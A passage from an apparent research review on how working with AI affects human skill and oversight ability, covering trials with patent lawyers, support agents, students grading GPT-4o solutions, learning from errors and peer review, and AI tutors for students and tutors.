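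The second experiment is the best guide to the size of the effect on arithmetic, because it was larger than the first and didn't have the first one's flaw. Even a 6-point gap probably doesn't mean that people lost arithmetic skill, since adults don't forget fractions in a quarter of an hour. The group without AI had just practised on 11 similar problems, one of which came up again in the final three, while many in the AI group had only read answers. Liu and colleagues also suggest two reasons people may give up. People who have watched an AI finish in seconds may come to find ordinary effort slow, and people who haven't struggled with a problem may not know that they could solve it.

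As with the programmers, how people used the AI was related to how they did later. In the second experiment, the 61% of the AI group who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarifications solved 76%, about the same as the group without AI. But people who had the assistant and reported never using it solved 89%, 12 points more than the group without AI, though they had worked under almost the same conditions. So the people who relied on the AI least were probably more able or more determined to begin with, even though the groups had done similarly on the opening test. Such differences must also explain part of the low score of those who asked for answers, which weakens the case for asking for hints instead.

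For an overseer, giving up may be a more immediate risk than losing knowledge. Someone who has accepted forty AI summaries in a row may skim the next document that comes without one, even though they know how to read it properly.

### Patent lawyers after three months

The trial closest to professional oversight work is *Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?* (2026), by the MIT economist David Autor and six Google researchers. It followed 133 patent lawyers at 11 US firms for three months, some with an AI drafting tool and some without. Independent attorneys scored the lawyers' work without knowing who had the tool. Nordqvist (2026) reports in *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience* that access to AI raised the quality of drafts by 0.34 standard deviations after 10 days and by 0.38 after 90.

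At the end, all the lawyers marked up ("redlined") a patent draft without AI. This is similar to an overseer's work because it involves finding and correcting weaknesses in someone else's text. A Korean-language summary, *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과* (2026), gives the results by experience. Senior lawyers who had worked with AI scored 0.45 standard deviations higher than seniors who had not, which would put the average AI-using senior at about the 67th percentile of seniors who hadn't used it. Juniors (less than seven years' experience) showed no average gain, and their scores spread out in both directions.

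The AI narrowed the gap between junior and senior lawyers while they used it, because juniors' drafts improved more, but widened it afterwards. In Lichtenberg's *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ says AI is a paradoxical ‘skill-disequalizer’* (2026), Autor warns young professionals about an "illusion of competence". A junior whose drafts keep improving has good reason to think they are learning.

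However, only 24 juniors did the unaided task, 17 who had worked with AI and seven who had not. With groups this small, the margin of error on the difference is roughly 0.9 standard deviations either way, so the trial could not have reliably detected a gain among juniors as large as the one among seniors. It found no sign that junior lawyers learned to review from three months of AI-assisted drafting, but it did not show that they failed to learn.

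The evidence for the gain among seniors has weaknesses too. Only 91 of the 133 lawyers completed everything, and those who dropped out may have differed from those who stayed. The trial's registration, Autor's *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers* (2025), describes a plan to train the AI group to use the tool for patent drafting, so some of the later advantage might come from the training. The plan allowed for up to 350 participants, with twice as many in the AI group as in the other, partly to help Google gain users for the product. Google paid for the trial and supplied the tool, but the scorers did not know who had used AI, and the result for juniors does not make the tool look good.

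Other research on lawyers is more encouraging for beginners. In a randomised trial at the University of Minnesota, which Midwest Frontier AI dates to April 2026, about 100 second- and third-year law students drew legal rules out of a set of materials, applied them and revised the analysis. Students who used AI early in the process did better later, even without it, as Daniel Schwarcz, one of the researchers, explains in the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*. Perhaps the AI gave them a sounder grasp of the rules, which they then had to apply themselves. Three months of assisted drafting may offer less of that, because the tool can help again at every step. But the later work in the trial built on the earlier work, so the students may have carried forward better material as well as better skills.

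### When the assistant goes down

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support agents at one company as it introduced an AI assistant in stages. Riva and colleagues report that the assistant raised the number of problems the agents solved per hour by 15% on average, and by 30% for the least skilled and least experienced. During unplanned outages of the assistant, the agents kept part of the gain.

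An accidental outage is in some ways a better test than a planned one, since the workers are doing their real job and have not prepared for an experiment. What they learned may also be easy to retain. The company had trained the assistant on text from its best performers, so new agents spent the day reading good replies to questions that customers would ask again. Customers' responses also gave the agents some indication of whether a reply had worked. These conditions are much closer to a kind learning environment than those of most oversight work.

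However, an agent might answer faster during an AI outage by repeating phrases the AI had suggested that morning, without having developed better judgment. The most skilled agents gained little speed from the assistant, and the quality of their work declined slightly. The study does not show whether any agents became better at noticing bad suggestions.

In other studies, people kept none of the improvement once the AI was gone. Shen and Tamkin cite a study in which consultants without technical training could do data-science tasks with AI but lost the ability when they lost access. The researchers who ran it compared the AI to an exoskeleton. Shen and Tamkin also cite experiments on everyday writing, such as performance reviews and welcome emails, in which AI improved the text but people wrote no better on the next task without it. But the AI did no visible harm to the people in these studies.

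### Who loses and who gains

Experience alone does not determine who gains or loses skill when working with AI. Senior patent lawyers seem to have gained from it, while the Polish endoscopists, also experienced, did worse when they worked without it. New support agents kept some of their gains, but junior lawyers showed no improvement on average. In the study of programmers, people without AI scored higher at every level of coding experience, probably because even those with ten years' experience were new to Trio.

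What the AI leaves for the person to do may matter more. Detection software takes over the search, which is the skill in question. A patent tool gives a senior lawyer a complete draft to judge against years of knowledge and compare with how they would have written it. A junior lawyer may see only a fluent document. An AI draft is a kind of worked example, and worked examples help when they are correct and the learner studies them. Research on expertise reversal finds that beginners usually benefit most from worked examples, so one might expect juniors to gain more than seniors. The widening spread of the juniors' scores would fit a group in which some studied the drafts and others simply sent them on, although with so few people it could also be chance.

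Among both the programmers and the people solving fractions, those who asked the AI for explanations did better than those who asked for answers. They chose how to use the AI, so the comparison partly reflects differences between the people themselves. Stronger evidence comes from a high-school mathematics trial, in which a tutor that gave hints avoided most of the harm done by one that gave answers.

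People's confidence seems to affect how much they check. Lee and colleagues surveyed 319 knowledge workers and found that those who trusted AI more reported less critical thinking, while those with more confidence in themselves reported more. The survey collected self-reports at one point in time and did not test skill. If the pattern is real, it is a problem for oversight, because people have most reason to trust a system that rarely fails, and those who trust it are less likely to notice when it does.

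### How long the effects last

Most of these tests took place within an hour of people losing the AI. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately and acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the effect would have lasted until the next day. Some of it may just be surprise at losing the tool. The programmers took their quiz in the same session as the task. The earlier research on practice showed that results straight after training can be the opposite of later results, so the 17-point gap might grow or shrink over a month.

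Contractor and Reyes had undergraduates learn an unfamiliar topic and write an essay about it, some with ordinary generative AI. The AI users scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on tests taken without it, and they kept their advantage a week later, the longest delay in the student experiments that Riva and colleagues describe. The advantage was larger for students who had used the AI to explain ideas than for those who had it write for them, but again the students had chosen how to use it. This suggests that working with AI doesn't always harm learning. However, the students had a test to prepare for and so were trying to learn, which may not be true of an overseer with a queue to clear.

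A 2018 study by Rinta-Kahila and colleagues examined accountants who had relied on an automated system for more than ten years. Lenharo reports that when they lost the system, they had forgotten how to do several routine parts of their job. The system was not AI, and the study followed a single group, but it is the only one of these studies in which people had gone without practice for as long as a working overseer might.

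There is little evidence about periods between a week and a decade. The patent trial ran for three months with the tool still in use, so it cannot show whether senior lawyers keep their gains after they stop using it. The programmers had to type questions to their AI in a chat window. Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be greater with agents that carry out a whole task themselves, because composing a question at least makes people think about the problem.

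The most useful missing fact is how quickly people recover once they work without AI. If the Polish endoscopists had mainly stopped paying attention, a few weeks of unaided work should bring their detection rate back. If they had lost ability, recovery would take longer, and a clinic would need to schedule practice before an outage. The Norwegian trial might already contain part of the answer, since its last phase consisted entirely of unaided work, but the paper doesn't report the first weeks of that phase separately from the later ones.

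## Whether finding faults in finished work teaches the person who finds them

When an AI system does the work first, much of what remains for people is checking it. If checking taught them enough, it could make up for the practice they lose. In a trial at Purdue University, students who graded AI solutions to hard algorithm problems did about as well on exams as students who solved the problems themselves, although the trial could have missed a modest difference. In older experiments, people often learned from studying mistakes, but they usually had to explain or correct the mistakes, which many oversight jobs don't require.

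### The steps of critique

Before reading a solution, a thorough critic predicts what a good one would contain. They then compare the solution with that prediction, find the first step that goes wrong, explain why it is wrong, and fix it.

Predicting makes critics recall what they know, which strengthens memory. Comparing may teach little by itself, because a person can see that two answers differ without knowing which is right. Locating the first wrong step requires following the reasoning, since later steps may be wrong only because they build on that one. Explaining connects the fault to a principle that applies elsewhere. A reviewer who writes "clause 14 is bad" has learned less than one who writes that clause 14 lets the supplier leave without notice. Repairing the fault is the step most like doing the work oneself. It also tests the diagnosis, because the critic has missed something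 if the corrected version still fails.

An overseer who only has to give a verdict may sense that a draft is wrong and reject it without ever working out why. The employer gets the same verdict as if the overseer had worked it out, and gets it sooner.

### The Purdue trial

Dickey, Mertzanidis and Psomas (2026), in *Is Solving Better Than Evaluating GenAI Solutions?*, studied 220 students in a third-year algorithms course in spring 2025. Each of six homework assignments had three ordinary problems worth 30 points each, which everyone was assigned to solve, and a much harder fourth problem worth 10. For the first three assignments, about half the students were assigned to solve the hard problem themselves, while the others gave it to ChatGPT (GPT-4o) and graded its answer. The graders had to point to any fault they found and argue whether it was minor or major. The two groups swapped roles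 for the last three assignments. The researchers had tested the hard problems beforehand and kept those that GPT-4o consistently got wrong.

One of these problems was about building an amusement park ride from spare parts, each a series of one-foot climbs and drops. The ride has to start and end on the ground and never go below it, and the builder can use any of the parts in any order. Students had to design an efficient algorithm that finds the length of the longest possible ride, and prove the algorithm correct.

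The parts might be DDUU, UU and DD, listed in that order, where U means a foot up and D means a foot down. The best ride starts with UU, which climbs to two feet. DDUU then drops to the ground and climbs back to two feet, and DD ends the ride on the ground. The total length is 8.

The model failed to sort the parts. An algorithm that takes them only in the order listed has to leave out DDUU, because it would start the ride by going underground. The algorithm finds only UU followed by DD, with a length of 4.

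In many of its answers the model also stored too little information. The method it tried to use, dynamic programming, builds a solution from smaller cases and keeps their results in a table. Let L(i, h) be the length of the longest ride that uses some of the first i parts and ends at height h. Part i has length s(i), changes the height by c(i), and dips d(i) feet below its own starting point. Once the parts are in a suitable order,

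L(i, h) = the larger of L(i − 1, h) and L(i − 1, h − c(i)) + s(i)

The first option leaves part i out. The second adds it to the end of the ride, which is possible only if the ride is already at least d(i) feet high. With N parts, the answer is L(N, 0), the longest ride that ends on the ground.

This table has two dimensions, one for the parts and one for the height, but the model often used only one. A table that kept just the longest ride so far would not record the height. Given UU, UUUU and DD, it would keep the six-foot climb made from UU and UUUU, which DD cannot bring back to the ground, and discard UU on its own, which DD would have completed.

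Faults like these are easy to miss. Dickey and colleagues' own summary of the correct solution describes sorting the parts by the lowest point each one reaches. But DDUU and DD reach the same lowest point, and the ride works only if DD goes last. The summary omits, perhaps for brevity, the separate ordering needed for parts that lose height overall.

A student could earn credit for showing that the model's method fails on a small example and explaining that it never sorted the parts. The student did not have to work out the two-dimensional table. The next table compares the steps the Purdue graders had to take with those needed to vote on Chatbot Arena.

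| Step | In the ride problem | Required of Purdue graders | Required of Arena voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict | Sketch a method before reading the model's | No | No |
| Compare | Check the model's method against the sketch, or try it on a few parts | Partly | Partly |
| Locate | Notice that the model never sorts the parts | Yes | No |
| Explain | Show why the order matters | Yes | No |
| Repair | Sort the parts and add height to the table | No | No |

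### What the exams showed

The midterm gives the clearest comparison of total scores, because by then one group had only graded the hard problems and the other had only solved them. The graders averaged 60.7 points out of 101 and the solvers averaged 61.8. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 4.8 points lower for the graders to 2.6 points higher.

Everyone had done both activities by the final exam, so the two can be compared using scores on each half of the course, but not total scores or course grades. On first-half material, students who had graded the AI's solutions scored 71.4% and those who had solved the problems scored 73.2%. On second-half material, graders scored 46.4% and solvers 45.9%. Averaged over the two halves, graders scored about 0.7 percentage points lower, which is well within the margin of error.

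Each exam also had a question based on the same idea as one of the hard homework problems. The midterm question asked students to schedule trading strategies so that profits did not build up too fast. As with the ride, they had to sort the items and fill in a table, this time with three dimensions. It was so hard that at least half of each group scored zero, so it could not have revealed much of a difference. On the final's matched question, which was more informative, graders averaged 5.4 out of 15 and solvers 5.8. By a rough calculation, the true difference could be anything from 1.7 points in favour of solving to 1 point in favour of grading.

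The trial was a weak test because the two groups did mostly the same work. Only 10 of the 100 points on each assignment differed, and everyone solved the other three problems. The result suggests that a course can replace a little hard practice with critique with little loss of learning. The trial did not test people who only check work, which is close to what many overseers do.

The researchers had picked problems that the model got wrong, so the students grading its answers could soon have guessed that every answer contained a fault. An overseer has to decide each time whether there is one. GPT-4o is an old model, so a course that repeated the exercise with a current model would probably have to plant the errors.

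The exams tested whether students could construct algorithms and proofs. Nobody tested whether the graders had become better at finding faults in new AI solutions, so the trial may have missed a benefit that would matter to employers of overseers.

In the first half of the course, graders and solvers had almost equal average homework scores on the hard problems, but in the second half graders averaged 6.7 out of 10 and solvers only 4.2. The two tasks had different marking schemes, so these scores do not measure learning. But they fit the idea that a student can diagnose a fault without being able to produce the right answer. Dickey and colleagues suggest asking students in future assignments for both a case where the algorithm fails and a corrected version.

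### Learning from deliberate mistakes

Finding faults has compared better with problem solving when learners also corrected them. In *Using erroneous examples to improve mathematics learning with a web-based tutoring system*, Adams, McLaren and colleagues (2014) taught decimals to 208 middle-school pupils. One group identified, explained and corrected a fictional student's mistakes, while the other solved equivalent problems and got feedback. The first group did better on a delayed test and was better at judging whether answers were correct.

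The Learning Scientists' *Learning Math from Errors* reports that pupils of varying ability benefited from working on mistakes. But the pupils who did this liked their lessons less than the others did, so here too learners preferred the less effective method.

The pupils had better conditions for learning from critique than most overseers do. The mistakes reflected common misconceptions, so finding one taught pupils about an error they might make themselves. *To err is human, to explain and correct is divine*, which seems to describe the same experiment, indicates that both groups were told whether their answers were correct. Pupils could therefore find out when they had misdiagnosed a mistake, whereas an overseer may repeat a misdiagnosis for months.

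Other experiments suggest that people need some prior knowledge to benefit from studying faults. Große and Renkl (2007) taught people probability using either correct solutions only or a mixture of correct and incorrect ones. People who already knew a fair amount later did better on unfamiliar problems if they had studied the mixture, while those who knew little did better if they had studied only correct solutions, which is consistent with research on expertise reversal. A second experiment found the same pattern, and people who studied incorrect solutions gave fewer explanations based on the principles of probability. Looking for faults may therefore distract people from the ideas they most need to learn.

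People probably learn from examples, whether right or wrong, partly by explaining them. Dickey and colleagues cite a 1989 study by Chi and others in which learners who explained a worked solution to themselves in terms of its principles gained understanding that they could apply more widely. Abler students may explain more, so this study alone does not prove that explaining caused the gain. Experiments on decimals by Durkin and Rittle-Johnson (2012) and on algebra by Booth and colleagues (2013) are stronger evidence. According to Dickey and colleagues, incorrect examples improved conceptual understanding, especially when students were prompted to explain them. The students could usually compare the incorrect examples with correct ones. Overseers often can't do this, because if they already had a correct version, they would have little need for the AI's.

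People can also learn from reading good work. In *The worked-example effect*, Schwonke, Renkl and colleagues compared a computer tutor with a version that added worked examples and gradually removed steps from them for students to fill in. Students who had the examples reached a similar level of procedural skill in less time. If overseers improve after months of reading AI output, some of the improvement may come from reading its good parts rather than from finding faults.

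### Learning by reviewing other people's work

A student who reviews classmates' essays is in some ways closer to an overseer than one who corrects planted errors, because nobody has decided in advance what is wrong with them. Lundstrom and Baker (2009), in *To give is better than to receive*, studied 91 students in nine classes on writing in English as an additional language. *How does giving comments in peer assessment affect students?*, a University of British Columbia blog post, describes the method. All the students worked on the same sample essays. The "givers" suggested improvements, for example to the thesis statement. The "receivers" rewrote the essays using suggestions already written in the margins.

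So the receivers practised fixing weaknesses that had already been pointed out, while the givers had to find them themselves. Among beginners, the givers' own writing improved more over the term, particularly in organisation, development and coherence. There was no overall difference at the intermediate level, though givers did gain more among intermediate students taking their first English course in the United States, who the researchers assumed were new to peer review. That comparison came after the main result, and the assumption is doubtful because other countries use peer review too. The result for beginners still suggests that people learn more from working out what is wrong than from carrying out someone else's corrections, as an overseer does when working through a model's list of faults.

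Beginners gained here, whereas beginners in the probability experiments did better without incorrect solutions. This may be because almost anyone can suggest some improvement to a beginner's essay, while a person who knows little probability may not notice a wrong step.

Judging a paper also seems to teach more than only reading it. Cho and MacArthur (2011) had some physics students review other students' papers and had others only read them. The reviewers later wrote better papers of their own than the readers did.

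Across 54 controlled studies in schools and universities, peer review raised academic performance by an average of 0.31 standard deviations. *The impact of formative peer feedback on higher education students' academic writing* pools 24 studies and reports a gain of 0.91 over no feedback and 0.33 over self-assessment. In nearly all of the 54 studies, students received feedback as well as giving it, so nobody can tell how much of the gain came from reviewing. This makes the averages less relevant to overseers of AI, who give feedback all day but may never get any.

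*Toward a Learning Science for Complex Crowdsourcing Tasks* (Doroudi, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) describes the experiment most like rating work. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small online jobs, answered questions that typically took several web searches. Before the test questions, some of them checked two solutions by other workers, including notes on how those workers had searched. The table shows each group's accuracy afterwards.

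| Training before the test | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 48% |
| Solved two questions and then saw expert solutions | 51% |
| Solved two questions | 54% |
| Checked two solutions by other workers | 55% |
| Read two expert solutions | 61% |

Checking seems to have taught people about as much as solving, and less than reading good work. But many people left during the training, and only 25% of those assigned to solve extra questions finished a test question, compared with 44% of the checkers. The remaining solvers may therefore have been unusually able or determined, in which case checking may teach somewhat more, relative to solving, than the table suggests.

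In a second experiment, Doroudi and colleagues showed checkers only solutions that met a length threshold, which they used as a sign of quality. Checking then taught people more than reading expert solutions did. The choice of work to check may therefore matter as much as the way people check it. Overseers might learn a good deal from checking strong AI answers with full working, provided they read the working, but they would see little worth imitating if they spent the day rejecting careless answers.

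### Other studies of people checking AI work

*VArsity* (2025) describes a power engineering class in which 30 students looked for three errors in a solution by ChatGPT o1. Eleven found all three and seven found none. One student solved the problem before reading the model's solution, got the same wrong answer, and did not know how to proceed. Solving a problem first is good practice, but it cannot expose an error that the critic shares with the AI. The paper does not measure whether the students learned anything from the exercise.

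Another approach is to have people explain AI-assisted work they have submitted as their own, which they may not know well. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), students who had coded with ChatGPT remembered less of their own submissions than students who had not, both immediately and 48 hours later. *Allowing Generative AI in CS1 with Code Review Interviews* (2026) reports on a beginners' programming course that allowed AI but required students to discuss their code in interviews. Of the 94 students surveyed, 58 said the interviews helped them learn, and 65% agreed that the interviews helped them avoid relying too much on AI. Test scores did not change significantly. Because the course combined AI use with interviews, the interviews may have offset some harm from the AI, or students may have overestimated how much they were learning.

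### Whether real checking meets the conditions

These studies suggest that people learn from critique when they know enough to find the fault, have to explain and repair it, and then find out whether they were right. Seeing good work alongside bad and using the same ideas again soon probably also help. No experiment has varied all these conditions, and the evidence for feedback comes partly from tasks other than critique.

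Chatbot Arena voters need not explain or repair anything, and they get no feedback. In *Learning from the Crowd*, Mamykina, Smyth and colleagues found that people learned nothing measurable from repeated judgment under such conditions. They had 240 Mechanical Turk workers identify the main nutrients in photographed meals. Workers who judged 20 meals without feedback were no more accurate at the end than at the start, yet they were more confident in their answers than workers who had seen other workers' answers or assessments. Workers who got an expert's corrections and explanations improved by 7.5 percentage points.

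Some of the workers in that experiment also had to mark other people's answers as correct or incorrect. They were right 70% of the time, while workers answering for themselves were right 76% of the time. The two groups judged different items, so the gap means little, but marking was clearly not the easy part of the job. Mamykina and colleagues note that most crowd work has no correct or expert answer to give as feedback.

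Talking to another rater is a poor substitute for expert feedback. In *Working in Pairs* (2018), crowd workers did better work while they could discuss it with a partner. When they later worked alone, they did better only if an expert had given feedback after the discussion and the new tasks were related to the old ones. The researchers think the feedback probably caused this later improvement.

Professionals who correct AI drafts are in a better position to learn. A radiologist who edits a machine-written report knows enough to find a fault and has to repair it. But the radiologist often doesn't find out later whether the edit was right. The radiologist can also fix a sentence without thinking about why the system got it wrong, and so may not notice when it makes the same mistake on the next patient.

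Scientists who use AI to write code usually get some feedback, because they can run the code. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) collected researchers' accounts of how they checked such code. About 53% mentioned running it, 3% automated tests and 2% review by another person. Running a program reveals a crash but may not reveal a wrong formula that produces a plausible graph. If the program crashes, the researcher can ask the AI to fix it without working out the cause or repairing the code themselves. Professional code review, in which colleagues comment on each other's changes, requires more of the reviewer.

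Overseers also have less to learn from when an AI system makes fewer errors. Suppose a reviewer reads 200 outputs a week, 3% of which contain a fault, and finds half of the faults. The reviewer then has three a week to explain and repair. If the next model makes half as many errors, the reviewer will find only one or two, and these may be subtler. Academic reviewers face a version of this problem. *Altruism as enlightened self-interest*, an editorial on how peer review develops the reviewer, recommends reading manuscripts that are not yet ready for publication, because published papers alone do not show the full range of problems. It treats informative feedback as perhaps the hardest condition to meet.

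An employer could test much of this on existing staff by randomly assigning some overseers to give verdicts only and others to explain and repair a few faulty items each day, with the same feedback for both groups. A month later, everyone would look for faults in new outputs and do some of the underlying work themselves, without AI. The Purdue trial tested only whether people could do the underlying work. If explaining and repairing improved fault-finding but not the underlying work, the employer would know that critique can train overseers but cannot replace practice at the job.

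## Learning from tutors and from expert feedback

An overseer who keeps misdiagnosing the same fault may need a tutor or senior colleague to point out the mistake, and that person can also help the overseer find the next fault alone. The kind of help seems to matter. In a trial with high-school students, compared with practice without AI, a chatbot that gave answers lowered later exam scores, while one that gave hints left them about the same. Some teachers who supervised an AI tutor said they had learned from it, but nobody tested their teaching. Expert feedback improves performance on average but worsens it surprisingly often.

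### What good tutors do

Chi and colleagues, adapting earlier research, describe a typical tutoring exchange in five steps. The tutor asks a question, the student tries to answer it, the tutor gives feedback, the two improve the answer together, and the tutor checks that the student has understood. Someone who only supplies answers skips most of these steps.

Suppose an AI-drafted supply contract lets the buyer leave at the end of the year with 90 days' notice. A later clause renews the contract for another year unless the buyer gives notice at least 120 days before the year ends. A buyer who gives notice in mid-September meets the 90-day deadline but has missed the 120-day one. A trainee reviewer reads the draft and approves it.

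A tutor would first find out why the trainee missed the conflict between the two clauses, whereas a colleague who gives answers would mark them and move on. The trainee may have skipped the later clause, read both without comparing them, or not known what automatic renewal means, and each calls for different help. The tutor would then give the smallest hint that might work, perhaps asking how the buyer would get out of the contract. If that failed, the tutor could mention that two clauses deal with notice, and only after that work through the dates with the trainee.

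Tutors have to wait between hints, because students learn little from a question if the tutor answers it. In VanLehn's *What Do Human Tutors Do?*, tutors who assign a short text typically let the student read it silently to the end, although they could interrupt after each paragraph to ask questions.

A 1975 study by Wood and Middleton, described by VanLehn and colleagues (2007), suggests how much the amount of help can matter. They watched young children learn to assemble a puzzle. The children learned most from tutors who adjusted their prompts to give just enough information for the child to move forward. Three tutors mostly showed the child the whole assembly and then asked the child to repeat it, which Wood and Middleton called "disastrous". This is only a correlation, so the better tutors may have differed in other ways too.

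Adjusting help also means withdrawing it. One simple rule is to give slightly more help after a failure and slightly less after a success. A trainee who has found conflicting deadlines in three contracts after a prompt should get the fourth contract without one. The evidence for this is mostly indirect. It includes the joystick experiment, in which guided learners retained less, and the research on expertise reversal.

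A related approach is to adjust the difficulty of the problems. AEI's *AI works in education when it makes learning harder, not easier* describes a programming course in which an AI system estimated what each student knew and chose the next problem to match. These students scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on a handwritten final exam without AI, and complete beginners gained the most. None of these studies made the comparison an employer of overseers would most need, between a mentor who gradually withdraws help and one who keeps giving it.

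### Hints and answers in high-school mathematics

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes a field experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the experiment ran at a large school in Turkey in autumn 2023, with four 90-minute sessions in about fifty classrooms. One group practised with textbooks and notes. A second group also had GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT. A third had GPT Tutor, which used input from teachers and gave hints instead of answers, according to Knowledge at Wharton.

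| | Practice score, compared with no AI | Later exam without AI, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | No significant difference |

These are relative changes, so a student who would otherwise have scored 60 on the exam would score about 50 after practising with GPT Base. Bastani and colleagues conclude that students used it as a crutch.

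GPT Tutor avoided most of the harm in this trial and is often presented as its success. But KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* points out that students who used it did no better on the exam than students who had practised alone, despite having solved far more practice problems. It's also unclear from the trial how much of the protection came from the hints, because the two chatbots also differed in the teachers' input.

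Students also have to use a tutor to benefit from it. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a two-year trial of Khanmigo in 18 Tennessee middle schools. Khanmigo is an AI tutor, set up in this trial to coach students through online maths exercises without giving answers. Access to the exercises and the tutor raised achievement by about 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, similar to the gain from the same exercises without AI. Almost every student tried Khanmigo, but the median student messaged it in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. In most messages, students just entered an answer or clicked a suggested prompt.

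Overseers might behave much the same way. An overseer with a long queue has little reason to open a coaching window, and one who has missed a fault doesn't know they need help.

### University students with AI tutors

In *AI Tutoring Outperforms Active Learning* (2024), Kestin, Miller and colleagues had 194 students in a Harvard physics course take one lesson with an AI tutor and another in class, where students work on problems together and the lecturer gives feedback. The students learned more than twice as much with the tutor, in less time. According to KQED, the tutor was instructed to encourage students to try a problem before revealing the answer, and Kestin gave it the feedback notes prepared for the class. Students could also work at their own pace with the tutor, so the trial does not isolate the effect of encouraging them to try first.

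A chatbot can help people learn even when it isn't told to act as a tutor. The week-long essay-writing trial that Riva and colleagues describe used ordinary ChatGPT. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on it. All could search the web, and half could also use AI. They then immediately took a test without AI. Having had access to AI raised scores by 7.2 percentage points from a base of 56.3%, or 0.28 standard deviations (earlier accounts give 0.27).

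Part of this gain may come from cheating. Students with AI access broke the test rules more often, and leaving out those who admitted it reduces the gain to 0.15 standard deviations. A week later, nobody broke the rules, and the gain was 3.9 points, or 0.21 standard deviations. If AI made no difference, chance would still produce a gap that large about 7% of the time. The second essays, also written without AI, give some further support, as graders rated the AI group's 0.24 standard deviations higher.

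Contractor and Reyes classified 61% of the AI users as working with the AI, mainly by asking it to explain concepts, and 9% as having it do the work. Those who had it do the work handed in better first essays but had no advantage when they wrote without it. These students also chose how to use the AI, so the comparison is only suggestive.

The task may explain much of why an ordinary chatbot helped these students and harmed the ones in Turkey. Students learn mathematics largely by solving problems, so a chatbot that supplies the solution takes away the practice. A student reading about carbon capture can learn from an explanation, which a chatbot can provide at once. Students with AI spent a little less time writing and a little more reading and searching. They also knew that they would take a test and could win money for correct answers.

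Oversight involves both kinds of learning. A new reviewer can learn what an indemnity clause is from a chatbot's explanation, but finding a bad one in a forty-page contract is more like solving a problem. This suggests that an AI mentor can safely explain background knowledge but should be slower to point out faults.

### Teachers who supervised an AI tutor

Overseers may also learn from the AI whose work they check. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team, 2025) reports a test of an AI tutor under human supervision, run by a team from Google and the education company Eedi. Over seven weeks, 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five UK schools did maths exercises on Eedi's website, some with written hints and others with a tutor available by chat. In some chats, chosen at random, one of 17 experienced teachers wrote the messages. In the others, LearnLM, an AI model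 that Google had trained for teaching, drafted the messages, and a teacher approved, edited or replaced each one before the pupil saw it.

The teachers approved 76.4% of the 3,617 drafts with no more than two characters changed. When they made larger changes, they often did so to stop LearnLM from asking further questions of a pupil who already understood. Pupils got the first question on the next topic right 66.2% of the time after a supervised AI session, compared with 60.7% after a session with a teacher alone. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 1.4 points in favour of teachers alone to 12.4 points in favour of supervised LearnLM.

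The teachers' approval rate, like that of Claude Code users, is weak evidence of careful checking. After the trial, the teachers reviewed the drafts they had changed and found five factual errors. The LearnLM Team reports this as 0.1% of all drafts, but the review would have missed any error in a draft that a teacher had approved unchanged. Since only five errors are known, at least 12 of the 17 teachers caught none, and the group had very little practice at catching errors, which is the most important part of oversight.

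The team interviewed five of the teachers, chosen at random, and three described some professional growth. One used to try to work out each pupil's misconception herself and now preferred to ask why the pupil had chosen an answer. Another compared reading the drafts to watching a colleague teach. She also said she was now disappointed when a session had no AI suggestions, which might be an early sign of dependence or just a liking for easier work.

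Three people's accounts cannot show that the teachers improved, especially when the organisations behind the tool collected the accounts. People can admire a good question without being able to think of one during a lesson. Still, the first teacher described a specific change that researchers could check. The teachers also ran sessions alone, so the team could have compared the questions they asked in the first and last weeks, but it did not report such a comparison.

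A larger trial may not settle this either. Eedi Labs plans to recruit 1,200 pupils for *Testing the efficacy of AI tutoring in secondary mathematics* (2026) and to record the tutors' feelings and experience, but the outcomes listed in the registration include no test of the tutors' skill.

### AI advice for human tutors

Tutor CoPilot leaves the human tutor in charge of the conversation. When the tutor presses a button, the tool offers three possible replies to the student, which the tutor can use, edit or regenerate. LearnLM offers a single draft, according to a comparison of the two in Stanford SCALE's *Research Notes*. Choosing among three replies might teach a tutor more than approving one, because the tutor has to think about why one is better, but neither trial tested this.

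In *Tutor CoPilot*, Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) randomly gave the tool of that name to about half of 783 tutors who taught mathematics by chat. The tutors' 1,013 students, mostly in elementary school, took a short test on each lesson's topic. Students passed in 66% of sessions when their tutor had the tool and in 62% when the tutor did not. Among the lowest-rated third of tutors, the tool raised the pass rate from 56% to 65%.

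Wang and colleagues also sorted the tutors' messages into higher-quality and lower-quality types. The table lists six of these types, each with an equivalent for someone mentoring the contract reviewer.

| Tutor's move | Quality | Equivalent for a reviewer's mentor |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the student to explain an answer | Higher | Ask why the reviewer approved the notice terms |
| Ask a question that guides thinking | Higher | Ask how the buyer would leave the contract |
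| Confirm a correct attempt | Higher | Confirm that the two deadlines conflict |
| Tell the student to try again | Lower | Return the draft marked "check again" |
| Give the answer | Lower | Mark both clauses and supply new wording |
| Encourage in general terms | Lower | Write "good effort" |

Tutors with the tool asked students to explain their thinking about 10% more often than other tutors did, and relied less on general encouragement. They may have learned better habits, or they may have been sending what the tool suggested. They used it in only 29% of their sessions, so learning could explain some of the difference, but the study does not compare their habits in sessions with and without it. In a survey at the end, tutors with the tool rated themselves no better at recognising or fixing students' mistakes than the others did.

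Wang and colleagues leave to future work the question of whether tutors retain what they learn from the tool. A company could test this fairly cheaply by switching the tool off for a random half of its users and comparing their tutoring over the next few weeks with that of tutors who never had it.

### What people learn by tutoring

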